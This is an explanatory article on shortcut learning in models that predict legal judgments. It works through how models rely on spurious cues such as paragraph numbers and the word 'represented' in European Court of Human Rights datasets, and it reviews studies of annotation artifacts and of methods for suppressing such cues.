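# Shortcut learning in language models that predict or make legal judgments

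## How a model can reach the right judgment from the wrong words

In legal judgment prediction, a computer model predicts the outcome of a legal case from a text describing it. The outcome might be a violation of a human right, a criminal charge, or an employee's win or loss against an employer. Researchers have built such models for the European Court of Human Rights, courts in China and India, and British employment tribunals, and the published scores are often high.

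A high score means that the model's answers match the courts' answers, but it doesn't show which words in the text led to those answers. A model may output "violation" because the text describes a prisoner whom the police held for months without a hearing, or because it contains a stock phrase that court staff use in such cases. As long as the phrase and the violations occur together, the model gets the same score either way. Relying on the phrase becomes a problem when it appears in a case without a violation, or when someone asks for the grounds of the model's decision. Machine learning researchers call this kind of reliance "shortcut learning".

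### What goes in and what comes out

Most models that predict legal judgments take a statement of the facts and return one label from a fixed list. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark for legal advice to laypeople in Chinese civil cases, notes that existing methods generally assume a professional wrote the statement. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) notes that most studies start from facts somebody has already stated, so they skip the step of determining the facts from the evidence, which can be the main dispute in a real trial.

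The text given to a model usually comes from the judgment itself, because courts publish judgments and researchers can rarely get claim forms or case files. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, therefore distinguish forecasting, which uses only what people knew before the decision, from classifying outcomes afterwards. They warn that many studies risk only classifying outcomes, using texts whose wording may give the result away.

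Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens: words, pieces of words, numerals and punctuation marks. Each token is assigned a list of numbers, and everything the model computes starts from those lists. The numeral in front of a paragraph and the word "torture" are both tokens, and nothing in the format indicates that only the word is part of the legal content.

There are two common ways to get a legal outcome from a language model. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey, distinguishes systems that fine-tune a model on legal data from systems that use an existing model as it is. To fine-tune a classifier, researchers take a model already trained on a lot of general text (the usual example is BERT, released by Google in 2018), add a final layer that gives each possible outcome a score, and run thousands of decided cases through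 it in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the correct outcomes would have scored slightly higher. Simpler classifiers use no neural network and assign a weight directly to each word or short phrase.

Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The user writes an instruction, adds the facts and asks for an answer. For example, Watson and colleagues told the large language model DeepSeek to answer "win", "lose" or "other". One version of the prompt had no examples, and another included five decided claims with their outcomes.

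A fine-tuned classifier learns the regularities of one legal dataset, including the useless ones, while a prompted model uses regularities from its general training text and from any examples in the prompt. That training text may include published judgments, so Watson and colleagues caution that the model could also answer correctly by remembering the case.

Researchers often grade these systems by macro-F1. For each outcome class one first computes precision, which is the share of the model's "win" answers that really were wins, and recall, which is the share of real wins that the model labeled "win". The F1 score combines the two:

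F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. In the employment dataset of Watson and colleagues, 48.8% of claims are losses, 39.5% are wins and 11.7% have some other outcome. A program that always answered "loss" would be right 48.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.22, because its F1 would be 0.66 for losses (precision 0.488, recall 1) and zero for the other two classes. Macro-F1 can therefore expose a program that ignores the rare classes, but not one that gets every class right for a bad reason.

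### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

People use the terms "spurious correlation" and "shortcut" loosely, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey led from the Technical University of Darmstadt, defines them formally for tasks that map input features to a target. In a legal case, the input features are everything in the text, from the conduct it describes to its punctuation, and the target is the outcome. The relevant features are the ones a model should use to solve the task. A spurious correlation is any correlation, however strong, between the target and a feature that isn't relevant. For example, if a phrase occurred in every violation case and in no other case, its correlation with the outcome would still be spurious if the phrase had no bearing on whether a violation took place. A spurious correlation becomes a shortcut when a model bases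 its decisions on it.

Finding a spurious correlation between certain words and a label in a legal dataset does not prove that a model uses those words as a shortcut, so the model must be tested too. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, ran such a test on a dataset of sentence pairs in which the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" (the odds of that label are 2.86 times as high when the word is present). They had one language model rewrite inputs to remove a suspicious feature while keeping the meaning that determined the correct label, and had a second language model check the rewriting. They then measured how far a classifier's probability for the associated label fell. BERT relied on nine of ten candidate features, while RoBERTa, a close relative trained on the same data for the task, relied on six. In a sentiment task, the procedure found correlated features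 but none that the model exploited.

Some spurious correlations exist in the world itself. The running example in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* is a program that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so a watery background predicts the label, although a landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird. Other spurious correlations come only from how someone collected the data. If every waterbird picture in a collection carried a photographer's signature and no landbird picture did, the signature would predict the label perfectly in that collection but not outside it.

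A shortcut in legal data could reflect a real pattern or an accident of how the data was collected. Suppose claimants with a lawyer win more often, partly because lawyers turn away weak claims. That link would exist outside the dataset and would probably hold for next year's claims too, but a tribunal may not find a dismissal unfair because the claimant had a lawyer. Or suppose a researcher downloads the successful claims from one archive and the failed claims from another, and only the first archive prints a reference number at the top of the page. The reference number would then predict the outcome in the researcher's dataset, but not for claims from a third archive.

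Under this definition, whether a feature is relevant depends on the task. For a program that sorts birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the shape of the feet might be spurious. Calling a correlation in legal data spurious therefore requires first deciding what the model is for.

### Why training rewards shortcuts

Training looks for the weights that minimize the average error on the training cases, (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is the text of case i, yᵢ is its outcome, f is the model, N is the number of cases and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model's answer moves away from the true outcome. The penalty depends only on the answer and the outcome, not on the reasons for either. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) observed in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that when a crude rule gives the right output most of the time, training provides little incentive to learn a better one.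 *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same point about each update to the weights, which does not distinguish a feature that made the task learnable from one that merely accompanied it.

The relevant features are in the text too, and a model could in principle use those alone. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives several reasons why models often don't. Training tends to find whatever is easier to learn, and a fixed phrase is easier to learn than an unjustified interference with family life, which can take many forms and may need several pages to describe. The relevant features are also often noisier than the spurious ones, in which case the shortcut predicts better on the data at hand. Very large models can also memorize the few training cases that the shortcut gets wrong, which brings training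 error to zero without the model learning much about the law.

Ordinary testing does not catch these shortcuts. Researchers commonly set aside part of one collection of cases as a test set, so the test cases come from the same court, drafting staff and archive as the training cases, and a quirk that held in training also holds in the test. The field has also had little reason to look for shortcuts. Feng, Li and Ng (2026) find in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that most research on the task aims at better scores on standard datasets. According to Liang, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction*, the mainstream methods rely heavily on statistical correlation between facts and results. A method that picks up one more quirk therefore gets a better score and looks like progress.

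An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Imagine a court that finds for the applicant in exactly half of its cases. Each text holds two cues. One is legal, say whether the authorities gave the applicant a hearing, and it points to the right outcome 80% of the time. The other is a drafting quirk, say a turn of phrase in the opening paragraph, and it points to the right outcome 95% of the time. Once the outcome is fixed, the two cues are independent of each other. The best way to combine them is to give each a weight equal to its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), with a plus sign if the cue points to the applicant and a minus sign if it points to the state, and to add them up:

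- legal cue: ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39
- drafting quirk: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

When the cues disagree, the quirk outweighs the legal cue by 2.94 − 1.39 = 1.55, so the sum always has the quirk's sign. The best possible classifier using these two cues therefore always gives the answer the quirk points to, and its accuracy is 95%. Out of 1,000 cases, the cues disagree in 230, and the quirk is right in 190 of those. The legal cue only changes the classifier's confidence, which is about 99% when the cues agree and about 83% when they disagree.

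Then the court adopts a new template, and the turn of phrase appears at random. The classifier still relies on the phrase, so its accuracy falls to 50%. A classifier that used only the legal cue would still be 80% accurate. The two cues now disagree in half of all cases, and in those cases the classifier is wrong 80% of the time, though its confidence is still 83%.

Training worked properly in this example. The classifier was optimal for its data, and a larger dataset from the same years would have supported the same classifier.

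Real cases contain more than one legal cue, which weakens the result but doesn't eliminate it. Three independent legal cues of the same strength have a combined weight of 4.16, enough to override the quirk when all three agree. Two have a weight of 2.77, which is not enough. A classifier with those three cues and the quirk would score about 97% under the old template and about 75% under the new one. With the three legal cues alone, it would score 90% under both. A model trained on real judgments probably behaves more like this, relying partly on the law and partly on the quirk, with a loss of accuracy that appears only when the drafting changes.

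### From sentence pairs to current models

Researchers worked much of this out on natural language inference, a task with shorter texts and clearer answers than law. A model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must label whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote one hypothesis of each type for each premise in two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI.

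Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, although the correct label depends on how the hypothesis relates to its premise. The classifier got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI right, compared with 34% to 35% for always giving the most frequent label. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses seem to have used shortcuts to finish faster. To contradict a premise, they often used "nobody", "no" or "never", and to write a sentence that might or might not be true, they often added a purpose or a cause. Models that were given the premise also benefited from these habits. The best of three scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier had solved and 72.7% on the rest. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural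 Language Inference*, tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets and also found that it could do significantly better than always giving the most frequent label.

Cleaning the data is hard because removing one cue can create another. Gururangan and colleagues noted that if one deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word is left only in the other two classes and becomes a cue for those.

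McCoy and colleagues found a shortcut that uses both the premise and the hypothesis. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a model can get this right by assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis whose words all occur in it. The same rule gives the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In the MultiNLI training data, 2,158 examples supported the rule and 261 contradicted it, but about half of those 261 had a negation in the premise, which a model could use as another shortcut. On a test set built so that the rule often misleads, four models, including BERT, mostly scored below 10% on cases where the rule gave the wrong answer, while guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on cases where the subject and object were simply swapped. The training data had too few examples that required telling subjects from objects. A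 lack of capacity does not explain the failure very well, because other researchers had already shown that BERT handles grammatical tests that require this distinction.

Law has a fairly close parallel. The crowd workers knew the label before they wrote a sentence to fit it, and whoever writes the facts section of a published judgment often knows the outcome too.

The models of 2018 and 2019 were tiny by present standards, but much larger models still had the problem in 2024. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested large language models on several kinds of shortcut and found that the models still relied on shortcuts when the prompt included a few worked examples. Newer datasets are not much cleaner. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) had language models write the hypotheses in place of crowd workers. A hypothesis-only BERT classifier trained on the original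 SNLI scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, so the give-away words from the human-written text were even stronger clues to the label in GPT-4's text. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports a similar result for the second version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods and offers two answers per question. A small language model picked the right answer 83% of the time without seeing the question.

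Sentence structure can itself act as a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The largest version, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern and 40% when the same facts came in a pattern from another subject area. Replacing key words with their opposites barely lowered the score in the familiar pattern, even though it changed the meaning of the sentence. As an illustration, the paper gives a model that answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The paper also reports the effect in off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, on part of FlanV2, a dataset for training models to follow instructions. Courts have their own writing styles, and a model that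 associates a sentence pattern with a subject area could presumably associate one with an outcome.

Yu and Zhou (2026) tested in *Caliper* whether models rely on vocabulary when they answer questions about cause and effect. They replaced meaningful names with placeholders, so that "smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" became X₂, and left all the probabilities in place. On questions about the effect of an intervention, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points in five small models and 6.7 points in nine models of 70 to 671 billion parameters. In stories about vaccines, where everyday associations are strong, the small models lost 21.3 points. As a control, the study reports that accuracy on purely observational questions did not fall, but this is weak evidence because accuracy on those yes-or-no questions was already about 51%, near chance, and had almost no room to fall. The larger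 models also had to answer at once, without written reasoning, which is not how people now use the best of them.

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted all nouns from inference items and measured what share of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. For example, a model with 89% accuracy on a three-way task that kept 70% would still get a little over 72% of items right without any nouns. The systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset of items that people wrote to fool strong models.

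Memory of the old benchmark could explain the gap, so the researchers built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Some imitated the MultiNLI style, and others avoided its best-known cues. Without nouns, all eight large language models kept more of their performance on the imitation items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not" and "never", the advantage reversed in all seven models tested this way. That reversal is hard to explain unless the models relied partly on the removed words.

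In the same experiment, all eight models scored between 93% and 98% on intact cue-free items, so they could draw the inference without a cue. They also benefited from the cue when there was one. A score on the old benchmark could not have distinguished these two abilities. It is still unclear whether writing out reasoning before answering makes a difference, since only one model in the study, Grok 4.7, did so. Unlike all the others, it kept about as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI, but it showed the same preference for the MultiNLI style on the new items.

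How far this carries over to law is uncertain. A competent reader can check the answer for a short sentence pair in seconds, but judgments run to many pages and competent readers disagree about them. It would also be hard to write 368 new judgments without cues. Many legal judgment models are also fine-tuned BERT-type classifiers, to which the older, more pessimistic findings apply more directly.

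### Two yardsticks

If relevance depends on the task, a legal model has to be assessed against some standard of relevance. That standard could be the legal criteria, which are the considerations the law requires or permits a judge to use, or it could be the considerations judges actually use. The two overlap a great deal, since otherwise nobody could advise a client by reading statutes. They differ when an extralegal factor, such as sympathy for one of the parties, sways a judge, and when judges ignore a criterion that the law lists.

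A tenant's lawyer deciding whether to recommend a settlement needs to know the actual chance of winning before the court that will hear the case. If judges there are more lenient toward tenants with small children, although the statute does not mention children, then the children are relevant to a model that forecasts the outcome, and leaving them out gives the client worse advice. If a judge uses the same model to help draft the decision, the children are irrelevant under the statute, and a recommendation that depends on them is wrong even if it matches what the judge would have decided without the model. If widely used, such a model would also turn a tendency of some judges into the practice of the whole court.

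The view that the law is simply whatever the courts do would make the two standards the same. It works reasonably well for a lawyer advising a client, but it is no use to a judge, who can't decide a case by predicting the decision.

Accuracy against past judgments measures how often a model agrees with judges. It is only an indirect test of whether the model follows the legal criteria, and only to the extent that judges followed them. The drafting quirk in the invented example has no legal weight and did not influence the judge. It also can't help predict the outcome of a tenant's new claim, because it appears in the text of the judgment, which has not been written yet.

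In law, the grounds for a judgment matter as well as the result. The European Court of Human Rights interprets the right to a fair trial, in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, as requiring courts to give reasons for their judgments. Without reasons, a losing party can hardly know what to appeal against. Article 14 also prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights on grounds such as sex, race, language, religion or national origin. A court that decided against people because of their nationality would break this rule even when the legal criteria led to the same result.

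The European Union's AI Act classifies as high-risk those systems intended to help a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Providers will have to manage risks, examine their training data for possible biases, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment moved the start for this category to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". A tool that a law firm buys to forecast its own cases does not seem to fit this category, so the Act makes much the same distinction between predicting a court's decision and helping the court decide.

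## European human rights cases: paragraph numbers, a stock phrase and the accused state

The invented court's drafting quirk has a real counterpart at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained models on the court's judgments and found that a high score depended heavily on the paragraph numbers. Their models are old, but the study is still the clearest worked example of a shortcut in legal judgment prediction. It covers where the shortcut came from, what it did to the score, and what happened when the researchers tried to suppress it.

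### The court's cases as data

The Court hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The applicant alleges violations of particular articles, and the judges rule on those articles. Published judgments follow a fixed layout, with a section on the procedure, then numbered paragraphs on the facts, then the law and the ruling. Court staff write the facts section and finalize it only after the judges have decided.

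According to *The Judge Variable* (2025), this line of work drew attention in 2016 with an accuracy of 79% on a balanced set of 584 cases. Critics objected to the small sample and the lack of reproducibility, and similar methods did worse on larger datasets. In *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019) released about 11,500 cases, split into 7,100 for training, 1,380 for development (choosing settings) and 2,998 for testing. The training set had equal numbers of violations and non-violations so that models would not favor one answer. About 66% of the test cases were violations, roughly the same share as in the Court's database. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and these texts average about 2,500 words, so the best model encoded each paragraph separately and then combined the results. It reached a macro-F1 of 82.0 out of 100, compared with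 49.1 for a coin toss.

In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) released an enriched version of the 2019 dataset, with about 11,000 cases and the articles each applicant had invoked. For 50 of the test cases, a lawyer marked the paragraphs that supported the allegations. Passages marked by an expert in this way are called expert rationales. LexGLUE, a collection of legal benchmarks, includes a version of the 2021 dataset restricted to ten articles.

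Santosh and colleagues used both datasets for four tasks:

- Task J: did the Court find a violation of any article? (2019 dataset)
- Task B: which articles did the applicant allege that the state had violated? (LexGLUE)
- Task A: which articles did the Court find violated? (LexGLUE)
- Task A|B: given the allegations, which of those articles did the Court find violated? (LexGLUE)

They added task A|B because a model can do well on task A just by recognizing the topic. In the training data, 60% of applicants alleged a breach of the right to a fair trial (Article 6), and the Court found one in 85% of those cases. A model that answers "Article 6" whenever a text is about court proceedings will usually be right without weighing the facts. For the prohibition of discrimination (Article 14), the Court agreed with only 31% of the allegations. Task A|B gives the model the allegations, which the judges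 also know, so it only has to predict whether the state violated those articles.

### How inadmissible cases became non-violations

The Court checks some formal conditions before it considers the merits of a complaint. If an applicant missed the time limit or did not go through the domestic courts first, the Court declares the complaint inadmissible and never rules on whether the state violated the Convention. The 2019 dataset had only two labels for task J, and these cases were labelled "non-violation". Santosh and colleagues counted 2,608 of them among the 3,549 training cases with that label. The Court had therefore made no ruling on what the model was supposed to predict in nearly three quarters of the "non-violation" class.

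An inadmissibility decision also has a different layout from a judgment. A judgment introduces the applicant and the lawyers in the procedure section, which comes before the facts and uses up the first few paragraph numbers. In an inadmissibility decision this information stands at the beginning of the facts, almost always in one formulaic sentence that gives the applicant's name, nationality and legal representative. The dataset contains only the facts sections, so the difference in layout left two cues that have nothing to do with human rights:

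- The first paragraph number in the text averages 6.1 in violation cases and 1.8 in non-violation cases.
- The word "represented" occurs in 17% of violation cases and 68% of non-violation cases.

Since the two classes are the same size, a training text that contains "represented" is four times as likely to be a non-violation as a violation. Length is also a cue. Violation texts average 55 sentences and non-violation texts 35, because the Court needs fewer facts to dismiss a complaint on formal grounds.

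This is a case of outcome leakage, in which the wording of a text written after the decision reveals that decision. Here the result determined the type of document, which determined the paragraph numbering, even though nobody wrote the result into the facts.

To find out whether models used the paragraph numbers, Santosh and colleagues trained a baseline model on the unaltered texts. It scored 81.23 macro-F1 on the ordinary test set. When they deleted the paragraph numbers from the test texts, the same model's score fell to 51.16, about what a coin toss would achieve. Another model, trained and tested without paragraph numbers, scored 82.67.

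The fall may overstate how much the baseline relied on the numbers. Most of its training texts had them (some very short inadmissible cases did not), and an unfamiliar format can worsen a classifier's performance for other reasons. Still, every word of the facts remained, and the model could make almost no use of them.

It would also be a mistake to conclude from the 82.67 that the retrained model had learned the law. "Represented" was still in the texts, and so was the difference in length. When the researchers inserted that single word into the facts of a violation case, trained models switched to "non-violation". They do not report how often this worked. (Their text links the word to the "positive class", which would mean violations, but their own counts and the direction of the switch both link it to non-violations.)

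Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, rechecked the labels of the 2019 dataset. Of the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations, they found that only 652 were real non-violations. Most of the others were inadmissible, and some were violations that the keyword rule used to assign the labels had missed. The test set has the same problem. Of its 1,024 cases labelled as non-violations, 631 are inadmissible and 382 are real non-violations.

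Suppose a program recognized those 631 inadmissible cases perfectly, answered "non-violation" for them, and answered "violation" for everything else. Its F1 would be 0.76 for non-violations (precision 1, recall 631/1,024) and 0.91 for violations (precision 1,974/2,367, recall 1). Its macro-F1 would be about 84, higher than any score on this task in either the 2019 or the 2022 study. Averaged over the two classes, its precision would be 92 and its recall 81, close to the 90 and 79 of the best 2019 model. The resemblance doesn't prove that the model worked this way, but a score in the low eighties on this dataset is no evidence that a model can tell a violation from a non-violation.

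### Suppressing the cues

Paragraph numbers are easy to delete once someone has noticed them. To deal with cues that nobody had noticed, Santosh and colleagues developed a procedure that combines a very simple model, a lawyer and a special training method.

The simple model is a decision tree. It classifies a text by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text contains "represented", and the training algorithm picks the questions that best separate the outcomes. The researchers allowed each tree only three levels of questions. They noted the words it used, removed those words from the data, grew a new tree, and repeated this several times. To keep out rare words, they filtered the vocabulary by local mutual information:

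LMI(t, y) = p(t, y) × log( p(t | y) / p(t) )

Here t is a word and y an outcome. The logarithm is large if the word is much more common with that outcome than it is overall, and the factor in front keeps the product small if the word is rare. The first trees performed nearly as well as the BERT models, although they checked for only a few single words. On task J, the trees' score fell steeply only after five rounds of removal, so there were many substitute cues.

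A lawyer who specializes in the Court then sorted the words by whether each one, taken by itself, could be part of a legal argument. For task J she rejected "represented", "national", "Mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph", several of which fit the formulaic sentence about the applicant. Sorting the words took far less of her time than marking up thousands of cases would have.

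The lists for the other tasks are more debatable. For task A she rejected "arrested" and "detained", which one would expect in any complaint about unlawful detention. For task A|B she rejected "religious" because religion can come up under several articles and the word alone doesn't show whether a restriction was justified. The same is true of most words, so a test that considers each word separately will throw out some that matter in combination.

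The last part of the procedure is adversarial training. The model consists of a feature extractor F, which turns the text x into a list of numbers, and a classifier C, which turns those numbers into a prediction. For each unwanted cue k, the researchers added a discriminator Dₖ, a small network that learns to predict the cue from the same numbers. One discriminator predicted which state the case was against, another how long the text was, and another which of the rejected words it contained. Training then has two objectives:

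- for each discriminator: minimize L(Dₖ(F(x)), yₖ)
- for the extractor and the classifier: minimize L(C(F(x)), y) − Σₖ λₖ L(Dₖ(F(x)), yₖ)

L is the penalty for a wrong answer, y is the outcome of the case, yₖ is the true value of cue k, and λₖ sets how strongly that cue counts. Because of the minus sign, the extractor's total penalty goes down when the discriminators predict the cues badly.

A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and each discriminator lets training pursue both objectives at once. The layer passes the extractor's numbers forward to the discriminator unchanged, but multiplies the corrections that pass back by −λ. If a small change in the extractor's weights would help the discriminator detect "represented", training therefore makes the opposite change. Ideally, the extractor learns to produce numbers that still predict the outcome but from which the discriminator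 can only guess at the cue. Even then, a stronger discriminator might be able to recover the cue.

Suppressing all three kinds of cue, rather than only paragraph numbers, changed prediction scores little. The score fell from 82.67 to 81.53 on task J and rose from 67.32 to 69.26 on task A|B.

### Agreement with a lawyer

The prediction score can't show whether the remedy worked, so Santosh and colleagues also compared the parts of the text that influenced each prediction with the paragraphs a lawyer considered relevant. For the LexGLUE tasks, they used the 50 cases marked in 2021. For task J, their own expert marked 25 development and 25 test cases.

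To find the influential parts they used integrated gradients, a method that gives each token an attribution score, a number that estimates how much the token contributed to the output. One starts from an empty reference text x′ and moves in small steps to the real text x. At every step one computes how fast the model's output f changes when input number i changes slightly. The attribution is the average of these rates along the path, multiplied by the total change in that input:

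IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for the real text and its output for the empty one. The average over a path is needed because when a model's confidence is already very high, small changes to the input hardly affect its output, so even a decisive word could get a score near zero if measured only at the end of the path. To score a whole paragraph, the researchers added up the squares of its token scores and divided by the square root of the number of tokens, which partly offsets the advantage of long paragraphs.

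The measure of agreement is precision@Oracle, which Chalkidis and colleagues introduced for these cases in 2021 under the name R-precision. If the lawyer marked k paragraphs, the score is the share of the model's k highest-scoring paragraphs that the lawyer also marked. For example, if the lawyer marked 12 of 40 paragraphs and 5 of the model's top 12 are among them, the score is 5/12, or 42%. Picking 12 paragraphs at random would give 30% on average, the share of all paragraphs that the lawyer marked.

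The results, in percent, were as follows:

| Task | Cases | Random | Baseline | Numbers removed | All cues suppressed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J (development) | 25 | 38.67 | 39.04 | 41.81 | 44.42 | 0.164 |
| J (test) | 25 | 28.22 | 29.73 | 31.53 | 34.48 | 0.013 |
| B | 50 | 36.65 | 39.07 | 41.47 | 44.84 | 0.031 |
| A | 50 | 36.65 | 40.10 | 41.93 | 45.95 | 0.008 |
| A\|B | 50 | 36.65 | 41.36 | 41.86 | 44.91 | 0.071 |

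The baseline was barely better than chance, especially on task J, where it scored 0.4 and 1.5 points above random selection. Removing paragraph numbers improved results on every task, and suppressing the other cues improved them further. The consistency of these improvements is the best argument for the method, because each one is small and the standard errors are about three points.

The p-values compare the model with all cues suppressed to the model without paragraph numbers, so they test only the adversarial step, not the whole gain over the baseline. Two of the five are above 0.05. The usual correction for five comparisons requires p below 0.01, and only task A meets that threshold. Tasks B, A and A|B also share the same 50 cases, so their results aren't independent. The markings in those cases concern what the applicant alleged, not what the Court found.

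No model reached 50%, so more than half of each model's highest-scoring paragraphs were ones the lawyer had not marked. Some earlier models had done better on the same 50 cases. In 2021 Chalkidis and colleagues built models that had to select about 30% of a case's paragraphs and predict the allegations from those. The best of them scored 53.6 on this measure, against 35.1 for random selection. But these models also used shortcuts. They tended to treat any mention of a medical examination as support for an allegation of torture or ill-treatment, and any mention of an appeal to a higher court as support for an allegation of unlawful detention.

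Santosh and colleagues also had their expert rate 40 cases from task A|B, with each word shaded by its attribution score. On a scale from −2 to 2, her average rating for whether the highlighted words were sufficient for the prediction rose from 0.15 to 0.55 when the cues were suppressed, and her average rating for the absence of irrelevant words rose from 0.475 to 0.625. The order was random, but she had chosen the suppressed words herself, so a lawyer with no part in the project would have been a better rater.

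### Is the accused state always irrelevant?

Santosh and colleagues treat the accused state as a distraction. Applicants bring certain complaints mostly against a few governments, so the state correlates with the outcome, but judges are not allowed to find a violation because of which government is accused. However, they also mention patterns specific to particular states, such as prison overcrowding and procedural problems in child abduction cases, and it is less clear whether the state is a distraction in those cases.

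Suppose a prisoner complains of sharing a tiny cell with five others. If the text gives the cell's size, the name of the state should make no difference. But if it gives only the prison's name and the dates, an earlier judgment about overcrowding in that prison system would be a legitimate reason to believe the complaint, and the name of the state indicates that such judgments may exist.

The state can also matter because of its laws. Article 10 of the Convention, on freedom of expression, allows restrictions only if they are "prescribed by law", which in practice means the law of the accused state. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a case about printouts sent to a prisoner, the Court accepted that a Turkish statute provided the legal basis for the restriction, which nobody could check without knowing which country's law applied.

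Researchers predicting compensation have treated the respondent state as a legitimate input. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) presents a benchmark for predicting how much the Court awards for non-pecuniary damage (harm other than financial loss) after finding a violation. Models receive the facts, the respondent state and macroeconomic data.

A state's name can therefore indicate its government's reputation, which the legal criteria exclude, or its laws and the Court's earlier findings about it, which the criteria can include. Adversarial training can't remove one and keep the other, because it penalizes every trace of the state. When Santosh and colleagues suppressed only the state, the model's agreement with the lawyers rose on every task, by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and every prediction score fell, by up to two points. The model may have lost a shortcut that also worked on the test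 set, or it may have lost some relevant information, and these scores don't show which. Either loss makes the model less useful to a lawyer who wants a forecast.

Chalkidis and colleagues had already tried a cruder method in 2019. They used software to replace the names it recognized with tags such as LOCATION, then retrained their models on the result. This is a form of masking, which means removing or blanking part of the input to see how the output changes. The macro-F1 of their best model fell from 82.0 to 80.1, which they took as a sign of possible bias, while three other models lost less than a point. The word "represented" stayed in the texts because it is not a name.

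Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022), in *FairLex*, asked instead whether models are equally accurate for different groups. In their training data, 80% of the cases were against Central and Eastern European states. Their model scored 70.2 macro-F1 on cases against those states and 48.7 on cases against all others. In their comparison of several remedies, the weaker group's score started at 44.9. Adversarial training to remove information about the state raised it to 47.9. Drawing equal numbers of cases from both groups during training raised it to 48.9. The adversarial version also used equal sampling, so the adversarial part seems to have added nothing. When applied to the applicant's age, the adversarial method lowered the weakest group's score from 46.2 to 40.6.

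Prompted language models also show differences between groups. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) compared scores by respondent state and by the applicant's gender and age. Three small Llama models scored only 12 to 25 macro-F1 and differed between groups by less than two points on average. Four commercial models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, scored 46 to 60 and differed by five to seven points. Mekky and colleagues suggest that better legal reasoning may make models more sensitive to who the parties are. A simpler explanation is that the small models' low scores leave little room for differences between groups. The groups also contain different cases, so a gap between them doesn't show that a model used the name of the state. Showing that would require changing only the state in the text.

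### Later work on the same court

Much of the same team collected more detailed markings for *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023). Two specialists marked individual words in 40 cases, separately for each article that the applicant had invoked. The team measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Giving some models the text of the relevant Convention article as well as the facts raised macro-F1 from about 75 or 76 to about 81, but the models' agreement with the specialists hardly changed, at about 0.12 with one and just under 0.10 with the other. The specialists' agreement with each other was only 0.24, so the models' low agreement is partly due to the difficulty of saying what is relevant. But this difficulty doesn't explain why prediction improved by about five points with almost no gain in agreement.

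After finding the faulty labels in the 2019 dataset, Namazov and colleagues built a new one without inadmissible cases, with 1,573 real non-violations and as many violations. Legal-BERT, a BERT model trained on legal texts, scored an F1 of 0.77 on it, so the model must have used some signal other than admissibility. To identify that signal, they used two methods that extract the passages a prediction depends on, and asked a lawyer to judge the passages from ten cases in which the Court had found a violation. The passages neither supported a violation nor sufficed to establish one in seven of the ten cases with one method, and in nine with the other.

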